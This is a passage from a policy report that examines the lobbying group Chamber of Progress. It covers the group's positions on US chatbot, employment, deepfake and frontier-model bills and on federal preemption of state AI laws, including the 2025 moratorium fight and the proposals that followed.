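The group raised more specific objections in a 2026 letter on Maryland's HB 1250. The bill would have made chatbot operators "ensure" that their product "does not injure or harm a user". It would also have required monthly safety tests with published results and hourly warnings to users, and banned the use of chat logs to personalise advertising. Chamber of Progress (2026) argued that no software could meet an absolute guarantee of safety, and that the bill's definition of a chatbot covered maths tutors and parcel-tracking tools. It worried that a ban on financial, legal or medical advice would stop a chatbot from explaining a hospital bill. The group accepted that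 chatbots should disclose that they are AI and should not pose as licensed professionals. Nine days later it sent the same objections to the state senate about the companion bill, SB 827.

Most of this is reasonable criticism of the bill's drafting. The advertising argument is more self-interested, since personalised advertising is a main business of several of the group's partners, though it argued on behalf of people who cannot afford a subscription. The group also cited a review of 62 studies that found chatbots generally improve learning. That is a reason to exempt tutoring tools from the bill, but it has little bearing on whether other chatbots harm their users.

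According to CalMatters, in California's 2025–2026 session the group opposed AB 1018, on automated decision systems; SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act"; SB 951, on notice to workers displaced by technology; and AB 2564, on surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set prices.

SB 947 stops employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline people. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as the first such law in the nation in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Supporters included labour unions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Chamber of Progress's ally on copyright. They cited a ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for decisions about pay, layoffs and dismissals, and a fifth of those managers let it decide alone. The California Assembly Committee on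 Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Chamber of Progress among dozens of opponents, along with Uber and Lyft, but printed only other business groups' arguments. Those groups said the bill would burden companies of every size and regulate even low-risk software. Newsom had vetoed a broader version in October 2025.

SB 947 became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect in July 2027. Earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) protected "workers" and covered "deactivation", the term for removing a driver or courier from an app. The final text protects "employees" and no longer mentions deactivation. Legislators also removed a provision in an earlier draft that let workers sue for damages themselves. The final wording suits Chamber of Progress much better, since it does not want app drivers classed as employees. The drafts do not show who asked for the changes.

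Chamber of Progress supported California's SB 1159, under which AI systems would not count as a "person" entitled to comment on government decisions or request public records. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) reported that the bill's author pointed to some 20,000 AI-generated comments that may have helped defeat a plan to phase out gas appliances in Southern California. Cities and counties also backed the bill. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed it, arguing that it would obstruct public participation and do little about fraud. The bill passed with no votes against and went to the governor on August 28, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

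### Deepfakes

In August 2024, while fighting SB 1047, the group endorsed another California bill, AB 2355, which requires political advertisements to disclose AI-made or AI-altered material. In a statement from Chamber of Progress (2024), its state policy director, Robert Singleton, said the bill had "the makings of model AI legislation" for other states. He approved of letting campaigns keep using AI as long as voters knew about it. The bill became law that year.

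California passed two stricter election bills at the same time. AB 2655 required large platforms to block deceptive election content during set periods and to label other fakes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024). AB 2839 banned people from distributing certain deceptive election material. Courts have blocked both, while the disclosure law that Chamber of Progress endorsed has survived. The group's position on AB 2655 is unverified, so its attitude to removal duties has to be inferred from its positions on other bills.

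In July 2024, when senators introduced the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas of real people, Chamber of Progress objected that it would make social media sites and cloud services liable for what users posted and expose AI developers to a flood of lawsuits. In the group's *Senators Introduce the NO FAKES Act* (2024), Todd O'Boyle, its senior tech policy director, compared this to "cracking down on pen manufacturers in order to stop forged signatures". He also said platforms would have to monitor everything their users uploaded.

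This conflicts with Corcoran Street Group's 2024 filing, which recorded support for the same bill. Chamber of Progress may have changed its position, or Corcoran may have written "in support of" out of habit. The public statement is better evidence because Chamber of Progress issued it in its own name and gave reasons.

The sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, led by Senator Marsha Blackburn, say that AI should not give scammers and predators "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice or face. They introduced a revised bill in May 2026, according to her office's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), and it advanced in Congress the following month. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act* lists YouTube, owned by the group's partner Google, among the supporters. YouTube may have endorsed a later text than the one O'Boyle criticised, so its support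 is weak evidence that the group and its partner disagreed.

The group also opposed a Massachusetts bill, H.1615, on the commercial use of a person's voice or likeness. In a joint letter with CCIA, Engine and the Re:Create Coalition, it said the bill's exceptions for parody, satire and political commentary were too narrow. It did not object in principle to a right over the commercial use of one's voice or likeness, and it offered to help with the drafting. In 2026 one of its representatives appeared at a hearing on California's SB 1111, which adds digital replicas to the state's law on likeness, but the appearance alone does not show which side the group took. California enacted the bill on September 30, according to CalMatters' *SB 1111* (2026).

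### Who would bear the duty

The group has used other analogies like O'Boyle's pen comparison. The New York letter compared AI developers to a carmaker held responsible for every accident on the road, and the campaign page against SB 1047 quoted a writer who likened the bill to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang. All three analogies suggest the rule that the law should punish the person who misuses a tool and leave the toolmaker and the platform alone. The table compares that rule with the group's positions.

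| Bill | Who would bear the main duty | The group's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of the most powerful models | Against | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Large developers | Against | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers | Against | Law from January 2027 |
| SB 24-205, Colorado | Developers and companies using AI for important decisions | For delay and narrower rules | Law; start postponed in 2025 |
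| HB 1250, Maryland | Chatbot operators | Against | Unconfirmed |
| SB 947, California | Employers | Against | Law from July 2027 |
| SB 1159, California | People who use AI agents to flood public agencies | For | Sent to the governor |
| AB 2355, California | Political campaigns | For | Law |
| NO FAKES Act, federal | Makers of replicas, platforms and AI developers | Against in public | Pending |
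| H.1615, Massachusetts | Commercial users of a likeness | Against as drafted | Unconfirmed |

The rule fits the group's positions on election deepfakes and frontier models, but not its position on SB 947. The group opposed making employers responsible when they let software fire people, even though the employer is the user of the tool. Much of Colorado's law also imposes duties on users. The Massachusetts bill is a milder exception because the group objected to it on free speech grounds.

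A simpler explanation, which fits more of the record, is that the group opposes new duties on the kinds of companies that fund it, whether they build AI, use it to manage workers or host content. The two bills it backed without reservation would place almost no burden on those companies, so its endorsement of AB 2355 is little evidence of what regulation it would accept for its own partners. Even so, several of its criticisms of SB 1047 and HB 1250 were sound.

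Sexual deepfakes would be a better test. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, when the person in them asks. In a joint letter with Meta, TechNet and others, Google and Amazon, both partners of Chamber of Progress, accepted that duty and urged the House to pass the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. Chamber of Progress did not sign the letter, but that is not evidence that it opposed the bill.

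## Has it backed federal preemption of state AI laws, and on what terms?

It is unverified whether Chamber of Progress has backed federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Its documented statements criticise state AI rules, but none endorses the ten-year bar on state enforcement that the Senate rejected in July 2025, a shorter bar or a national AI standard. The group has fought state AI bills one at a time, and Congress could end most of those fights at once through preemption. The group's partners Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz have all asked for preemption.

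### Preemption with and without a replacement

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at how Congress had treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. It found three main reasons for preemption: to stop conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to keep outlier states from imposing their preferences on everyone else, and to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security.

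When Congress displaces state rules, it usually writes its own. States can require more than the federal rule does if it is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

A moratorium stops states from enforcing their laws for a set period, and Congress doesn't have to put anything in their place. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a detailed history of the 2025 proposal, describes preemption without a replacement as something Congress had never really done. That is slightly overstated, since Congress barred states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978 while dismantling its own controls. But airlines were an old industry that had been regulated for decades, whereas AI had almost no federal rules to dismantle.

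### The 2025 moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI. It also applied to cities and counties, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025).

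The House text had exceptions for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for provisions carrying criminal penalties. It also appeared to spare laws that treat AI like any other product, such as general privacy laws and bans on deceptive business practices, according to *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025). NAIA, which backed the moratorium, disagreed with that reading. It pointed out that most of the 20-odd state privacy and health data laws regulate algorithms in some form, and it was pleased that the text might reach them. Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably have blocked.

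Senate Republicans wanted to pass the budget bill by a simple majority, using a procedure called reconciliation. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they are mainly about something other than the budget. The House had attached its moratorium to $500 million for modernising government systems with AI, and Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* judged that this was unlikely to satisfy the rule. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants.

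The Senate parliamentarian approved this arrangement and then reopened her decision, which led to narrower wording. According to Obsolete, a state would be bound only if it accepted part of $500 million in new broadband money, but a state that did would also risk its share of the existing $42.5 billion programme. The offer was most tempting to poor and rural states, which were also less likely to regulate AI. Montana's expected broadband money equalled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York.

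On June 30, Cruz agreed to a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of artists' voices. They cut the moratorium to five years and added exceptions for laws on child safety and on a person's name, voice or likeness. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected that a law protecting people from AI will nearly always burden AI to some degree. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and early on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reported that Trump signed the rest of the bill on July 4.

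The vote shows that the provision had become impossible to defend, but opposition to preemption was weaker than the tally suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the compromise failed, and Republican leaders were pushing for preemption again by November.

### What the group said

Chamber of Progress's position during the moratorium fight, from May to July 2025, is undocumented. It may still have lobbied, since trade associations do much of their work in private meetings and in letters that the press never reports.

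Its closest known comment came seven weeks after the vote. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quoted Kouri Marshall, the group's director of state government relations: "Lawmakers should be inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state." Marshall lobbied state governments and said "the state", in the singular, so his remark reads as advice to a state's own legislators rather than a request to Congress. Readers could easily take it as support for preemption because the article was about the companies' push for federal action.

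Two groups with similar names could also be mistaken for Chamber of Progress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, published a coalition letter in June 2025 that "strongly" supported the ten-year moratorium. AI Progress, which welcomed the copyright section of a White House plan in March 2026, is also a separate trade group, but PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* lists several of Chamber of Progress's partners among AI Progress's members.

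Chamber of Progress's position can't be inferred from its partners' positions either, because they differed. Obsolete reviewed the partners' submissions to the White House in early 2025. Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal law overriding state restrictions on model development, and Google wanted preemption together with a national framework for the most powerful models. OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" framework. Amazon complained about a patchwork of state rules but did not explicitly ask Congress to override them.

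Two of the group's earlier positions offer some guidance, but they suggest different answers. Its outside lobbyists reported supporting the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, which would have replaced most state privacy laws with a federal standard. This suggests that the group is comfortable with preemption when Congress sets its own rules. The evidence is weak, however, because there is doubt about the same lobbyists' entry on the NO FAKES Act.

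The group had also praised California's disclosure law for AI-altered political advertisements as a model for other states, which is hard to reconcile with the view that states should stay out of AI altogether. A ten-year moratorium might have made that law unenforceable. Forty state attorneys general warned that the moratorium would nullify state protections against deceptive deepfakes, but the California law regulates campaigns rather than AI systems, so a court might have ruled that the moratorium didn't cover it.

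### The attempts after July 2025

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute and the Consumer Technology Association asked for preemption in response to a White House request for comments, according to Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025). The same request prompted Chamber of Progress's October 2025 letter, whose requests, as reported in the press, were about copyright.

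A month later Trump called for "one Federal Standard" and suggested that Congress attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that some drafts would have gone beyond a moratorium by replacing state rules with a narrow set of federal ones. On December 3, in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), Kovacevich called the NDAA "the last train leaving the station in 2025" and said members of Congress were naturally trying to get their AI bills on board. He was explaining how Congress works and took no side on preemption there.

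Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. In its statement *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, credited a bipartisan coalition of state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. A president cannot override state laws alone, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), so the order relied on indirect pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Laws protecting children or governing states' own use of AI would be safe, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *White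 House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* (Hayes, Schenck and colleagues, 2025). In *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, the Center for American Progress doubted that the administration would keep its promise on child safety. Six months later, states were passing more AI laws than before the order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

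On January 28, 2026, 43 organisations sent Congress a letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asking for temporary preemption of certain state AI laws. CCIA, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, which had all worked with Chamber of Progress on other issues, signed it, but Chamber of Progress did not. Most signatories were conservative or libertarian groups, and the letter praised Trump's "foresight", which a group that works mainly with Democrats might have found awkward. The missing signature is poor evidence that Chamber of Progress opposed the idea, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had openly supported a much longer moratorium, didn't sign either.

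The White House sent Congress its own framework on March 20, 2026, asking it to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for clients including Waymo, a Chamber of Progress partner, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping preemption ran "headfirst" into some lawmakers' long-standing reluctance to override states. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) included reactions from lobbyists, consumer advocates and publishers, but none from Chamber of Progress.

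The first bipartisan attempt came on June 4, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would have faced federal audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

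Those terms would have been awkward for Chamber of Progress, because its partners OpenAI and Google were among the companies facing audits and it had signed a letter opposing annual independent audits in New York. It might have wanted the preemption but objected to the audits. TechNet, a trade group with some of the same members, avoided choosing between the two by issuing a statement that welcomed the draft as a help to the "long-overdue conversation in Congress". Chamber of Progress's own reaction is unverified, as are its views on the December order and the March framework.

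By December 2026 Congress had moved towards minimum federal standards for AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a federal regulator for the most advanced AI, but none would override stronger state laws, so a company could face the new regulator and still have to comply with California's rules.

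CCIA has led the industry's case against this approach, and Chamber of Progress has had no comparable public role. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) introduced CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, as the leader of the industry side in a fight that tech companies had already lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. Schruers debated preemption with a Utah lawmaker and a privacy advocate on December 2, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

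### The argument from a patchwork

The usual case for preemption is that developers sell the same model in every state, and complying with 50 sets of definitions, tests and notices costs more than complying with one. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) reported in May 2025 that state legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills in just over four months. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added in its letter that even states without AI rules would be affected, because companies would design a national product to satisfy the strictest states. Chamber of Progress has used parts of this argument, especially the cost to start-ups, but in its known letters it used them to oppose particular bills.

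The number of bills overstates the problem, because most bills fail. Every state considered AI legislation in 2025, but 38 states adopted only about 100 measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025). BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* (2025) cites research that found 69 percent of those measures imposed no requirements on developers. If that figure is right, about 30 laws did bind developers, and complying with them is real work but far less than complying with 1,000.

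Critics also point out that state laws can differ without conflicting. Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium to name two state AI rules that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the moratorium's loudest advocates, replied that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI but gave no example of a contradiction. Colorado's requirement that companies keep hiring data only appears to conflict with Californians' right to have their data deleted, because California lets companies keep data that another law requires them to keep.

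A company can usually deal with such differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, but then California sets policy for people in Texas who never voted for its legislators. Congress has preempted state law before because of this outlier problem. Fifty-seven definitions also mean extra legal work, even if none of them contradicts another. Kak and Myers-West, who run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, are therefore too dismissive when they say the patchwork claim is "not grounded in fact".

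The 2025 proposal's lack of federal rules was a much bigger weakness. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sympathised with the wish for simpler rules but thought a moratorium without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. Past experience supports him. Industry warned of a patchwork of state laws when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and Scott Wiener noted six years later that Congress still hadn't passed a national one. A moratorium would also have given companies less reason to want a federal law, because it would have removed the pressure from the states. Even Obernolte, who supported the moratorium, had said in February 2025 that Congress "can't preempt something with nothing".

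Many supporters of preemption have since accepted this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes a consensus after the moratorium debate that preemption must come with a national framework. The objection therefore has less force against the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which offered federal audits. Critics of the draft replied that Congress could pass the useful parts by themselves, and Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls the rest "wrapping". In a letter published by ARI (2026), state lawmakers also objected to losing their powers while the technology was changing so quickly. Their worry is reasonable, because for three years the states would have had to wait for Congress to amend any federal rule that had fallen behind.

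The cost argument is strongest for small companies. The January 2026 letter conceded that large firms "may be able to absorb these costs" and based its case on start-ups. However, California's and New York's safety laws place their heaviest duties on large developers, so harm to start-ups is a weak reason to override them. The argument works better against Colorado's discrimination law, which also covers ordinary companies that use AI, but an exemption for small firms would solve much of that problem without taking power from any state.

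Large companies would save on paperwork if a single federal rule preempted state laws, but they would probably gain more from protection against states adding stricter requirements.

### The split among Democrats

Opposition to preemption became close to an official position on the Democratic left. In November 2025 the Congressional Progressive Caucus opposed any language in the defense bill that would preempt or suspend state AI laws. Sen. Markey's office (2025) released a letter urging all Senate Democrats to vote against the bill if it contained such language. The same week, the Center for American Progress published a report by Alvarez (2025), *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. In an earlier letter from Rep. Matsui's office, California House Democrats had objected to the ten-year version because it offered no federal alternative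 to the state laws it would block.

A smaller group of Democrats wanted federal action to restrain the states. When Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed his state's AI law in 2024, he warned that it would create "a complex compliance regime" and called on Congress to preempt it, according to the R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*. In 2025 his spokesman said he was "generally supportive" of a moratorium that would give Congress time to write national protections, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. Representatives Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined Trahan in releasing the June 2026 draft, Mollenkamp of Roll Call reported. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and by December Trahan was sponsoring a bill that would not preempt stronger state laws.

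A Democrat could support preemption in 2025 without accepting Cruz's terms. *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium* (2025), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, called ten years too long and objected to using a budget bill. It supported a three-year pause, passed through the normal legislative process, while Congress wrote a federal framework. That position would also suit a center-left technology group.

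Chamber of Progress is close to Polis in its view of Colorado's law, and its opposition to safety bills in California and New York sets it apart from the Democratic Party's left. But opposing a state bill doesn't commit anyone to supporting federal preemption. Nancy Pelosi and other prominent Democrats helped defeat California's SB 1047 without asking Congress to bar the state from trying again.

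Tactics could also explain why Chamber of Progress, which has Democratic allies, kept a low profile on preemption, if it did. The group was fighting New York's RAISE Act at the time and needed national Democrats to speak against it. A political consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the industry had made a mistake by attaching its demand to Trump's budget bill, because this made it harder for those Democrats to oppose individual state bills publicly.
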